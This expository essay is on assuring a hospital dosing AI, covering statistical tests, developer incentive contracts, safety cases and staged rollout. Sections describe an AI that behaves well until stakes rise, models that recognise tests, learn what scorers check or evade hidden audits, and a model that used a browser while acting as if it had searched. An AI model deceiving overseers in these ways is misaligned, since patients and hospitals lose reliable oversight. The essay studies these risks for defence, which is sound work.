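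Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, show how to control this using what a developer's decision to apply reveals about its beliefs. In our example, a developer that cares only about average profit won't apply unless it thinks it has at least a 2% chance of approval. If the hospitals lower the false-approval rate to 0.5%, which takes about 53,000 clean overrides, the chance that an applicant's AI is bad and gets approved is at most 0.5%. So if developers judge their own chances correctly, at most a quarter of approvals will go to bad AIs. Developers that dislike risk will be more reluctant to apply, which lowers that share somewhat.

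A strict threshold can also keep out good products that would earn little, because their makers may never apply. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) counts this as an error, just as it does when a good product fails the test. The paper also lets the company choose the size of its trial, and proves that a company whose product is worse than the existing one should choose the smallest trial allowed, because extra cases cost money and won't help a bad product pass. The hospitals should therefore set a minimum number of overrides themselves. If a developer is willing to go well beyond that minimum, that is mild evidence in its favour.

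Another way to keep good developers applying is to refund part of the trial's cost if the product passes. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, studied such a subsidy combined with trials that proceed in steps. In simulations based on data about antibiotics, the combination increased the benefit to society by more than 35% compared with ordinary trials. Suppose approval is worth only 1.2 times the cost of the trial. A developer with a good AI and an 80% chance of passing expects to get back 96% of its money, so it doesn't apply. If half the cost is refunded on approval, it expects to get back 136%. A developer with a bad AI and a 5% chance of passing still expects to lose more than 90%.

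### Releasing permission as evidence builds up

Bates and colleagues replace the single yes-or-no decision with a contract that lets the developer earn more when the evidence is stronger. They prove that the contract makes entering with a bad product unprofitable on average if and only if the permitted earnings, divided by the cost of entry, are an e-value. This follows almost directly from the definition. An e-value averages at most 1 when the product is bad, so the developer gets back at most its entry cost on average.

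Their main contract covers one batch of data, and their step-by-step version needs a fixed number of rounds. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, October 2026) extends the idea to evidence that accumulates with no fixed end. Either side may stop, and the developer may decide when to stop after looking at the results. The contract must remain unprofitable for a bad developer whatever stopping rule it uses.

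One version releases rewards at milestones. The hospitals keep a running e-value, such as the betting stake described earlier, and grant a permission worth *r* the first time the stake reaches *a*. A bad AI has at most a 1/*a* chance of ever getting there, so this permission is worth at most *r*/*a* to a bad developer on average. The whole contract deters bluffing if

*r*₁/*a*₁ + *r*₂/*a*₂ + … ≤ *C*

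where *C* is the entry cost. Suppose the hospitals want to release the AI to five of their number at a stake of 10, and to another 40 at a stake of 80. These permissions are worth 5 and 40 times the entry cost, and 5/10 + 40/80 = 1, so the contract just satisfies the rule. A bad developer has at most a 10% chance of the first permission and a 1.25% chance of the second. On average, each returns at most half its money.

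With the earlier test of wrong overrides (0.1% acceptable, 1% unacceptable), the AI would reach the first milestone after 255 clean cases and the second after 485. Releasing all 45 hospitals at once would require a stake of 45, which takes 421 clean cases to reach. The milestones let five hospitals start 166 cases earlier than that, but the other 40 start 64 cases later. If the first permission covered eight hospitals, it would use up 80% of the allowance, and the remaining 37 would have to wait for a stake of 185, which takes 577 clean cases.

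The developer keeps what it has earned even if the stake later falls. A hospital would want to be able to withdraw permission, and the guarantee still holds if it does, because withdrawal only reduces what a bad developer can earn.

### What these contracts leave out

All of this assumes honest data. Tetenov assumes credible data, Bates and colleagues rule out hidden actions that affect the outcome, and Hossain and colleagues set falsification aside because of its legal and reputational risks. The guarantee fails quickly if the developer can conceal results. Suppose an AI makes wrong overrides 1% of the time, and the log omits half of them. Its record will then show a rate of about 0.5%, and its chance of passing Wald's test will rise from about 5% to about 38%.

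The contracts also protect the principal from unprofitable bluffs, but that doesn't necessarily protect patients. In the milestone example, a bad developer that enters anyway has up to a 10% chance of getting its AI into five hospitals. With 50 overrides a day at each hospital and a 1% error rate, the AI would make about 900 wrong overrides a year. The patients never agreed to this risk, and the formula leaves out their injuries. The hospitals should therefore calculate one limit from the developer's incentives and another from the harm to patients, and use the stricter one.

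Low entry costs also make a track record easier to game. If a developer can test its AI in shadow mode for $10,000, and approval is worth $50 million, the false-approval rate has to be below 1 in 5,000 to make entering a bad AI unprofitable. The hospitals could raise the cost of entering a bad AI by requiring a deposit that the developer loses if the AI fails, but a large deposit would also exclude small companies with good products. Nobody knows exactly what approval is worth, since success at one group of hospitals could also help the developer raise money or win customers elsewhere.

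### An AI that behaves well until it matters

Everything above treats the AI as a product with a fixed failure rate that the developer may misrepresent. But an AI's failure rate could also depend on what is at stake, and then even an accurate record could be misleading.

In *A Theory of Credibility*, the economist Joel Sobel (1985) modelled how a person can game a track record. One person has to decide whether to trust another, whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. Someone with bad motives can then benefit from giving accurate and useful help for a long time, because this builds a reputation that is worth more later. Sobel's theory also describes when that person benefits from exploiting the reputation. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study secret sources of intelligence, write that in such models trust-building usually comes first and exploitation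 follows.

Suppose an untrustworthy agent gains 1 from each case in which others trust it and expects 1,000 more such cases. It will behave well whenever cheating would gain it less than 1,000. Its good behavior in small cases therefore shows only that it considers its reputation worth keeping.

Suppose the hospital thinks the dosing AI could be one of three types. A reliable AI practically never fails, a careless one fails 1% of the time, and a strategic one behaves perfectly on routine cases but would misuse broader permissions. The AI then makes 500 overrides without a failure.

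| Type of AI | Probability before | Chance of 500 clean cases | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 80% | 100% | 94.0% |
| Careless | 15% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Strategic | 5% | 100% | 5.9% |

The record nearly rules out a careless AI. But it slightly raises the probability that the AI is strategic, from 5% to 5.9%, because a strategic AI was as likely as a reliable one to produce this record. That probability would still be 5.9% after a million clean cases, so a hospital that needs to be 99% sure that the AI is reliable can't reach that level by counting clean cases.

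A clean record is more informative if a strategic AI sometimes slips. If such an AI failed in 1 routine case in 500, it would have a 37% chance of a clean record, and the probability that the AI is strategic would fall to 2.2%. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) describes a similar effect. In its model, one player supplies information and the other makes decisions and may have hidden motives, which is roughly the position of a hospital and an AI that controls a pump. When the possible conflict between them is large, the best arrangement for both starts with small stakes and increases them. A biased decision-maker then has a reason to behave well, because the larger decisions are still to come. It still gives in to temptation some of the time, so each good decision does improve its reputation. But fewer decisions remain as the stakes grow, and by the last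 one a biased player has no reason to protect its reputation.

People disagree mostly about the 5%. A sceptic can object that strategic behaviour requires a lasting goal, an awareness of being on trial and the same restraint in thousands of cases, and that it is far-fetched to attribute all this to dosing software. Someone who put the probability at 1 in 100,000 could mostly ignore the possibility. But an AI doesn't need a secret plan to cause the same statistical problem. It may have learned in training to be careful in situations that resemble tests and less careful elsewhere. Clean cases can't settle this disagreement, so other evidence about how current systems behave matters.

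### AI systems that recognise tests

AI models can often tell a test from ordinary use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. More capable models are probably better at it. Recognising a test lets a model behave differently during it, though recognition alone isn't misconduct, since an artificial scenario may simply look artificial.

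Suppose the dosing AI fails to spot 10% of worthless blood samples when its charts look like a test, and 16% on the wards.

The AI may be pursuing its own ends and taking care only when it thinks someone is checking. The extra care may instead be a habit left over from training, with no purpose behind it. Or the test charts may be tidier than real ones, in which case the AI is behaving the same way throughout and the test is easier.

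In each case, the test results make the AI look better than it is on the wards. The hospital would also find the gap hard to notice. If the samples were independent, it would need about 490 worthless samples in each setting for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16%.

An AI might also try to find out how a test is scored. If its training rewarded high scores, it could have learned to look for what the scorer checks and neglect the rest.

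A score means less once the AI being tested tries to work out how it is scored, whatever its reasons. This wouldn't show that the AI was building up trust to betray it later, since students also want to know how an exam is marked.

The ability to recognise tests weakens one of the sceptic's objections, that the AI would have to know it was on trial. A probability of 1 in 100,000 for the strategic type therefore seems too low for the most capable general-purpose models, though it may still be reasonable for a small program that only reads clotting results. The ability to recognise tests is not evidence that any AI has behaved well for a long time in order to exploit a larger permission.

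### Hidden audits, independent logs and realistic tests

Even a million routine cases could not distinguish a reliable AI from a strategic one, because both would handle them the same way. The hospital needs situations in which they would act differently. One option is a hidden audit, in which the AI seems able to misuse its authority but can't do any harm. After the 500 clean cases, the odds are 16 to 1 that the AI is reliable rather than strategic. If a strategic AI would misuse its authority in half of such audits, passing one raises the odds to 32 to 1. Passing five raises them to 512 to 1, which lowers the probability that the AI is strategic from 5.9% to 0.2%.

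But suppose a strategic AI recognises nine out of ten audits and behaves well in those, so that it has a 95% chance of passing each one. The hospital would then need 14 audits to learn as much as it would from one the AI couldn't recognise, and 68 to match the five. Even these numbers are enough only if the audits are independent. If the same people write them all, an AI that recognises one may recognise the rest. Audits also become less reliable over time, because a later model may have seen them in training, so the hospital has to keep replacing them and keep them away from the developer.

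The hospital could also run matched tests, giving the AI equivalent charts, describing some as a test and others as ordinary work, and comparing the results. A difference would be a clear warning, but finding no difference is weaker evidence, since the AI may have taken all of the charts for tests.

Independent logs mainly prevent gaming by the developer. The pump can record every rate it receives, and the laboratory and wards can record outcomes, in files that neither the developer nor the AI can change. If the pump's log shows 10,120 overrides and the developer's shows 10,000, the hospital should count the missing 120 as failures until someone explains them. Those alone would put the failure rate at 1.2%. Registering each trial and version in advance would stop a developer from reporting only its best one. But logs can't show how the AI would act with more authority, and people can still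 disagree about which deaths an override caused.

The hospital can also make its tests more like real use, for example by drawing them from recent charts on its own wards instead of textbook cases. This helps with an AI that has only learned to be careful in artificial situations. It helps less with one that behaves like the agent in Sobel's model, which waits for an opportunity worth more than its reputation, because a low-stakes test doesn't offer such an opportunity. A high-stakes test has to be either a convincing fake, which gets harder to make as models get better at recognising tests, or a real permission, which the AI could use to do real damage.

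## Evidence beyond the record: stress tests, limits on action and safety cases

A clean record can show that an AI rarely makes common mistakes, but it is seldom long enough to show that fatal mistakes are acceptably rare. For suspect blood samples alone, the dosing AI would need 82 years at one hospital to show a death rate below 1 in 10,000. A hospital that wants to decide sooner can look for other evidence about rare failures or reduce the damage a failure would do.

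### Near misses

A near miss is a case that could easily have ended in a failure but didn't. For example, the AI might keep the drip running, and the next test shows the patient's blood is barely clotting, but the patient happens not to bleed. If this happens after 1% of overrides, the hospital will see about 30 near misses in two months. A rise to 60 would be obvious, while a doubling of the death rate from 1 in 10,000 would probably go unnoticed in so few overrides.

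Waymo's recent incursions into closed freeway lanes were near misses of this kind, and they were enough for California to act before anyone died.

Turning near misses into a death rate is harder. The hospital has to multiply the share of overrides that leave a patient's blood dangerously thin by the share of those patients who die. If both are 1%, the death rate is 1 in 10,000 overrides. But showing that at most 1% of these patients die takes about 300 of them without a death. At one such patient per 100 overrides, that means about 30,000 overrides, the same number the rule of three requires when the hospital counts only deaths. Near misses save time only if the share who die can be estimated from other data, such as other hospitals' records of patients whose blood became equally thin for other reasons.

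Some disasters also happen without milder errors beforehand. For example, a faulty update could multiply every drip rate by ten overnight. And a fix may remove the mild errors but not the fatal ones, so deaths may not fall even if near misses do.

### Simulating the dangerous cases

A simulator can run thousands of charts overnight, but if it draws them at random, it will rarely hit the dangerous ones either. *Importance sampling* gets around this by simulating dangerous cases far more often than they occur and then giving each one less weight:

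estimated failure rate = (1/*k*) × the sum of (*p*/*q*) × *h* over all *k* simulated cases

Here *p* is how often such a case occurs in real use, *q* is how often it occurs in the simulation, and *h* is 1 if the AI fails and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose 1 chart in 1,000 is dangerous, and the hospital simulates 1,000 charts, half of them dangerous. Each dangerous chart has a weight of 0.002. If the AI makes a fatal error on five of them, its estimated rate of fatal errors is 5 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000 charts. A random sample of 1,000 charts would have included about one dangerous chart and almost certainly no fatal errors.

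Oversampling works only if the hospital knows which charts are dangerous, because it gives an imprecise estimate of the risk from dangers no one anticipated. The 500 ordinary charts have a weight of about 2 each, so a single fatal error among them would raise the estimate to about 1 in 500. Even if there are none, the rule of three allows a fatal error rate of up to 0.6% on ordinary charts, which is 60 times the ceiling.

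In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the method to small language models already trained to refuse harmful requests. They gave the models 313 such requests. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave its single most likely response. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, the model answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. If the dosing AI's output also varies from run to run, handling a chart correctly once is weak evidence that it will handle the same chart correctly on the thousandth run.

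To avoid sampling 10,000 responses, they altered each model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and re-weighted the results. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The probability of a harmful answer was also very sensitive to wording. In one case, an innocent rephrasing raised it from about one in a million to 19%.

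The method needs access to the model's weights, which a hospital that rents its AI won't have. It also relies on a second model to identify harmful answers, and it will miss kinds of failure that the altered model rarely produces.

An outsider can instead use a stepwise method, which Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most severe behaviour, make small changes to them, and discard any change that makes the behaviour milder than the current threshold. They then raise the threshold and repeat. If a tenth of the prompts pass at each of four steps, the final behaviour has a probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. They used this method to measure how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long answers, and needed as few as 200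 evaluations.

But Eshra and colleagues use random numbers to generate their prompts as strings of tokens, and the estimates changed a lot when they generated the strings differently. They therefore warn against reading the results as rates in real use. The steps also need a graded measure of severity, so the method depends on near misses. If the AI's errors are all either harmless or fatal, the search has no intermediate errors to guide it towards the fatal ones.

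Rare-event estimators can also go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes estimates that fall to zero for events that do occur. One method that avoids zeros overestimates instead, especially for the rarest events. A hospital would much prefer an overestimate, since an estimate of zero looks like proof of safety.

### Checking a simulation against reality

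Researchers rarely check simulations of AI behaviour against what later happens, but OpenAI has done so. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how they had an unreleased model write the next reply in recent ChatGPT conversations, counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and then counted the same kinds in real use after the release. Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The simulated conversations were also much harder to recognise as tests than ordinary evaluations.

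The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real software, and relatively little from changes in what users asked.

Forecasting that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's takes much less work and was about as accurate overall. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half. So the simulation is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a hospital most needs it.

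With an error of that size, a dosing simulation could predict one death per 100,000 overrides when the real rate was about 1 in 4,800, twice the ceiling. The dosing simulation would probably also be harder to get right, because it has to estimate how a patient's blood would have responded to a drip rate the patient never received. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of one million.

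### Forecasting from the worst cases so far

Another approach is to extrapolate. A language model has some probability of misbehaving on each input, even if it behaves well every time someone looks, and this probability measures how close it is to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) track how the highest probabilities grow as they try more inputs, then project that growth to larger numbers of inputs.

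For example, suppose the hospital runs the AI many times on each of 1,000 charts. The chance of a dangerous override is at least 0.1% (10⁻³) on the worst 1 in 100 charts, and 1% (10⁻²) on the single worst. Going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 moves the exponent a third closer to zero, from −3 to −2. If every further tenfold increase in charts does the same, the worst of 10,000 charts will have a chance of about 4.6% (10⁻¹·³³), and the worst of 100,000 about 13% (10⁻⁰·⁸⁹).

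More formally, they give each input with probability *p* a score ψ = −log(−log *p*). If *S* is the share of inputs that score above ψ, then extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for high scores

log *S* ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

In the main test, the researchers generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast how likely four Anthropic models were to give a specific harmful answer to whichever of 10,000 to 90,000 other requests was most likely to elicit it. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all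 the scores. Forecasts were much closer for multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

A fiftyfold error is large, but these errors mostly involved tiny probabilities, and a hospital might still learn whether to expect trouble in one request in a million or one in a hundred. The more serious limitation is that Jones and colleagues drew both sets of requests from the same source. They didn't test what happens when real use brings new kinds of requests.

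A later test was less encouraging. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took real prompts marked as toxic in a public dataset and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some scales of use. At each model's worst scale, the true figure was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were no more predictable than smaller ones. The test was harsh, since the forecasts used only 44 prompts and the figures come from each model's worst scale.

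Schwarzer and Niekum also explain why such forecasts fail. When a forecast is based on ten points, noise alone tends to make it too high. The shape of the tail also causes error, because a line fits badly if the scores curve upwards or level off. On several other measures, such as the length of a reply, their forecasts were too high, apparently because the scores approached a maximum. The most dangerous error occurs when the sample lacks a rare kind of input. Suppose 1 patient in 500 has a condition that the AI handles badly. A sample of 100 charts has an 82% chance of including no such patient, and the line will then describe only the other patients. But 10,000 charts will include about 20 patients with the condition.

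Their solution is to train the model until the forecast works. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error about sixtyfold and made the model less likely to reveal the password. But their first attempts on the toxic prompts broke the models, some of which replied mostly with asterisks. A gentler version cut the error only about threefold. They warn that training a model against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of real risk. A hospital should therefore check such a model with tests that the developer didn't use in training.

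### Making the worst outcome smaller

None of these methods can promise a death rate of 1 in 10,000 with much confidence. The hospital may do better to change what the AI is able to do. Since the break-even ceiling is *b*/*L* (an override's average benefit divided by the loss from a catastrophe), the rule of three gives the number of clean cases needed:

*n* ≈ 3*L*/*b*

Halving the worst possible loss halves the track record required. With a benefit of one day per override, a worst possible loss of 10,000 days requires 30,000 clean overrides, a loss of 5,000 days requires 15,000, and a loss of 100 days requires 300.

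A hard limit on the AI's actions can reduce *L*. The pump could end any override after an hour, or block the AI from raising a rate. The pump has to enforce the limit, because an instruction to the AI is only as reliable as the AI. Limits can also cap how many patients one fault can reach. If only a tenth of hospitals install an update in its first week, a fault that would have killed 100 patients in a weekend kills about ten.

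A limit that halves the benefit along with the loss doesn't reduce the number of clean overrides needed, because *L*/*b* stays the same. Limits can also fail. Suppose one cuts the worst loss from 10,000 days to 100 but fails 1% of the time. The average loss is then 199 days, and the hospital needs about 600 clean overrides instead of the 300 it would need if the limit never failed. About half of that average loss comes from the failures, so the hospital has to test the limit as carefully as the AI.

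### Checkers and fallbacks

A checker is a simpler program that can veto the AI. In argument templates written for Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) give the checker three guards, which cover the environment, the system's health and the system's behaviour. On the ward, these might check that the AI is permitted to treat this kind of patient, that the chart data are arriving properly, and that the order is within limits.

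As with two AIs that check each other, the hospital can't test the AI and the checker separately and multiply their failure rates. Suppose the AI proposes a dangerous override once in 1,000 cases, and the checker catches 99% of dangerous orders in tests based on human mistakes. The checker may catch only half of the AI's dangerous overrides, which would let one through in every 2,000 cases. Multiplying the separate test results would give a rate of one in 100,000.

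The hospital needs to know what share of *this* AI's dangerous orders the checker misses, and that share can change whenever either program does. To show that it is below 1%, the checker would have to catch about 300 dangerous orders without missing any. If one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous and the AI makes 50 proposals a day, collecting that many on the wards would take 16 years, so the hospital would have to produce most of them with stress tests. These should be mistakes the AI itself makes on difficult charts, since invented ones would only test whether the checker catches errors its designer could imagine.

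After a veto, something still has to control the pump. The dosing table is an obvious fallback because staff already know it well. But if the sample really is worthless, following the table and pausing the drip is harmful, and the veto has caused a missed override. Other fallbacks also depend on the circumstances. A car that stops when its software can't interpret the scene may be safe on a side street but in great danger on a freeway, and handing a decision to a pharmacist helps only if one is available. The fallback also has to work when the AI fails, so it shouldn't depend on the same network or chart software.

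### How a safety case joins the evidence

The hospital now has several pieces of partial evidence and needs a way to judge whether they are sufficient together. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and aviation, carmaking and healthcare later adopted them.

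In Bloomfield and colleagues' notation, a safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim is usually too vague to test, so the author makes it more precise and splits it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Each split needs its own justification. For example, an author who splits "the AI is safe" into "safe by day" and "safe by night" has to explain why nothing can go wrong when the day shift hands over to the night shift.

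The author then looks for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt the case. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. For example, finding a patient whom the AI killed would rebut the claim that it never kills. An undercutting defeater removes a reason for believing a claim but leaves open whether the claim is true. Finding that the log omits one death in three would undercut the record in this way.

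For computer-based safety systems, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a safety case with two parts. The first, *production excellence*, requires the supplier to have followed good engineering practice from the specification to the final tests. For the second, *independent confidence-building*, people separate from the supplier examine and test the finished product. The case needs both because a careful process can still produce a bad system, and testers can miss faults that a careful process would have prevented.

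Assurance 2.0, which the engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2021, makes doubt a formal part of the safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes it as combining a positive view (the argument for safety), a negative view (the defeaters, or reasons to doubt that argument) and a view of the remaining risk. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, which requires a search for objections so thorough that new information is unlikely to change the conclusion. That standard is hard to meet for an AI whose errors nobody fully understands.

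### A short case for the dosing AI

Suppose the hospital wants to let the AI keep the drip running when it judges a blood sample worthless. The safety case's top claim is that these overrides cause at most one death per 10,000 overrides. The safety case should show how that figure follows from the break-even formula, so that others can challenge it.

| Part of the case | Evidence | What it supports |
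|---|---|---|
| Track record | In shadow mode, second blood samples confirmed all 300 of the AI's proposals | The AI is wrong about a suspect sample at most 1% of the time |
| Hard limit | Engineers verified that the pump ends each override after an hour | A wrong override lasts an hour at most |
| Outside data | At other hospitals, 300 patients received the drug for an hour too long, and none died of it | Such an error is fatal at most 1% of the time |
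| Development | The developer's account of training and tests, and an independent team's review | The other results are unlikely to be flukes |

Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000. The hospital would get there with 300 cases of its own, which take about ten months to collect, and no patient would be at risk from the AI while it did so. (Each bound has 95% confidence, so the chance that both hold could be as low as 90%.)

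The timing of the second blood samples is one reason to doubt the log as evidence. In shadow mode the nurse still pauses the drip. If the nurse draws the second sample an hour later, some of the drug will have worn off, and the blood may look normal even though the first result was right. A wrong proposal would then be recorded as correct in the log. The hospital can avoid this by counting only samples that nurses drew within a few minutes.

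The multiplication may also be wrong because it assumes that the AI's errors affect patients like the 300 at other hospitals. If the errors mostly affect people who have just had surgery, and an extra hour of the drug kills 1 in 10 of those people, the death rate could be 1 in 1,000. The hospital would have to find data on surgical patients or exclude them from the permission.

The third defeater is a rebutting one. In a stress test, the AI keeps the drip running whenever the chart wrongly lists the sample as coming from the arm with the drip. If nurses make this charting mistake with 1 suspect sample in 500, the claim still holds, because the AI's error rate from this cause is only 0.2%. On a ward where they make it with 1 in 20, the death rate could be 1 in 2,000 and the claim would be false. The hospital should therefore restrict the claim to wards where it has checked the charts.

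### Disputes over AI safety cases

Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to adopt safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers use them for major decisions and that regulators use them to check compliance. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds: the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the AI could cause one but can be trusted not to, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. The dosing case relies mostly on outside controls, because the pump limits the damage even if the AI's judgment is poor.

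Feakins and colleagues object that in most of this work, developers argue for safety only at deployment, after they have finished a model, tested it and found nothing alarming. In other industries, the safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. An aircraft, they argue, is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. A case written afterwards can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company had already decided to do.

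This criticism is strongest where design decisions have predictable effects, as they do for the pump's controller. It is weaker for the AI's judgment, since nobody can trace how a choice of training data will affect the way it handles one suspect blood sample. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work well for frontier AI. Still, how a developer built a model is one of the few things that can justify high prior confidence in it, and a safety case that starts at deployment leaves out that evidence.

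But the hospital may have no choice. Barrett and colleagues note that companies that build on frontier models would benefit from safety cases for those models, but that developers don't currently make them available. Without one, the hospital can fill in only part of the development row in its table.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" because researchers have to argue that a model is safe when they should be finding out whether it is. He would rather have developers collect evidence and report the risk. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case includes collecting evidence about risk throughout development, so the objection applies to safety cases made only for deployment. That reply seems too quick, because even an author who starts early knows which conclusion the company wants.

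A better safeguard is to have someone else argue the opposite. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest finding defeaters by writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers consider a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues point out that authorities such as Britain's defence ministry have rejected risk cases, but those were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. The hospital could ask a pharmacist who opposes the AI to write the counter-case, and give that pharmacist the same data the developer has. It should also decide beforehand what it will do if the safety case fails, since the exercise is pointless if the AI will be deployed anyway.

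Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI can now write a safety case that looks coherent even though nobody at the company understands it. They propose that whoever makes the decision should have to show that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They tried this out on an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The danger is that the agent might secretly work against the company. Working through the case exposed timing problems, such as the delay between detecting bad code and responding to it, and code that is already in robots the company has sold. The hospital has the same problem if it reviews the AI's overrides each morning, because by then the patient has already received the drug.

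Tests of the decision-maker's understanding have been devised but not yet tried on anyone, so we don't yet know whether someone could pass them with a good briefing but no real understanding. A hospital could run a simple version itself by giving the head of the drug committee ten unfamiliar charts and asking what the AI will do with each one, and which part of the safety case would be in doubt if it did something else.

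## Giving and withdrawing permission in stages

A safety case too weak to justify ten years of overrides in 200 hospitals may be strong enough for one month on one ward. If the month goes well, the hospital can allow more. Many organisations introduce new systems this way, and the hard part is knowing how much one successful stage does to justify the next.

### The confidence horizon

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) show how to calculate how much longer a system can run before the chance of an accident exceeds a chosen limit, such as 5%. They call that amount of future operation the *confidence horizon*. They don't try to show that the failure rate is below a ceiling.

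Suppose the hospital is 92% confident that the dosing AI has no fault that could kill a patient, and the AI has made 1,500 overrides in a month without a death. The hospital doesn't have to estimate how likely different failure rates are in the other 8% of cases, because the method, a form of conservative Bayesian inference, assumes the least favourable one. For a forecast of the next five months, that rate is about one death per 4,200 overrides. An AI with that rate would have had a 70% chance of getting through the first month without a death, and it has an 83% chance of causing at least one in the 7,500 overrides of the next five months.

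The clean month lowers the probability that the AI is faulty from 8% to 5.7%, and 83% of 5.7% is just under 5%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident of five more months without a death. In general, the method takes the lowest possible value of

[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ]

where *P* is the prior confidence, *n* the number of past clean cases, *m* the number of future cases, and *q* the failure rate if the system is faulty. The answer depends on *m* only as a multiple of *n*. Bishop and colleagues give the prior confidence needed for several horizons:

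| Future operation, as a multiple of past clean operation | Prior confidence needed for 95% confidence of no accident | Horizon as a multiple of elapsed time, if the fleet grows steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 9.05 |
| 10 | 93% | 2.32 |
| 5 | 92% | 1.45 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 7% | 0.02 |

Confidence in the AI over a long future period depends almost entirely on the hospital's prior confidence. To be 95% confident over a period a hundred times as long as the past record, the hospital must be about 95% confident before it starts. Even for a period five times as long, the record raises its confidence only from 92% to 95%. A hospital that starts at 50% gets most of its confidence from the record, but a clean month then supports 95% confidence for only six more days.

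A mistake about the prior is therefore dangerous. If the hospital acts on 92% when its evidence justifies only 50%, the chance of a death in the next five months could be as high as 35%. If the 92% is sound, the permission is easy to defend, because the expected number of deaths over the five months is at most about 0.16, compared with 0.75 for an AI exactly at the ceiling of 1 in 10,000.

The times in the last column of the table are shorter because a growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. When new cars or hospitals join at a steady rate, total use grows with the square of time. Total use therefore reaches six times its current level when the elapsed time has grown by a factor of √6, or about 2.45. The horizon is the remaining 1.45 times the elapsed time, which is about 17 months after one clean year.

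Sudden growth shortens the horizon's duration much more. If five hospitals have a clean month, they have a record of 7,500 overrides and a horizon of 37,500, which would last them five more months. If 45 more hospitals join, the 50 together will use up that horizon in 15 days. If those 15 days are also clean, the record grows to 45,000 overrides and the next horizon lasts 90 days. These repeated 5% risks don't add up without limit, because a hospital that is right to be 92% confident faces at most an 8% chance of ever seeing a death.

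Bishop and colleagues think an assessor could plausibly be substantially confident that a simple system, such as a self-moving crane in a factory, has no dangerous faults, but not that a car that depends on machine learning has none. For the car, they instead use confidence in a very low accident rate, and they apply the method only to early tests. In their example, the assessor is 80% confident that the car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence that there will be no accident in the next period of operation. That period can then be up to three times the total operation so far. One car runs for a month, then three cars run for a month, then nine. The nine cars can then run for about four more months.

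The method also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. A single accident removes all the confidence built up so far. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, because a car that meets such a target should almost never have an accident in its first 100,000 kilometres. It would be too strict later, when even a good system will have had some accidents.

### Koopman's objection

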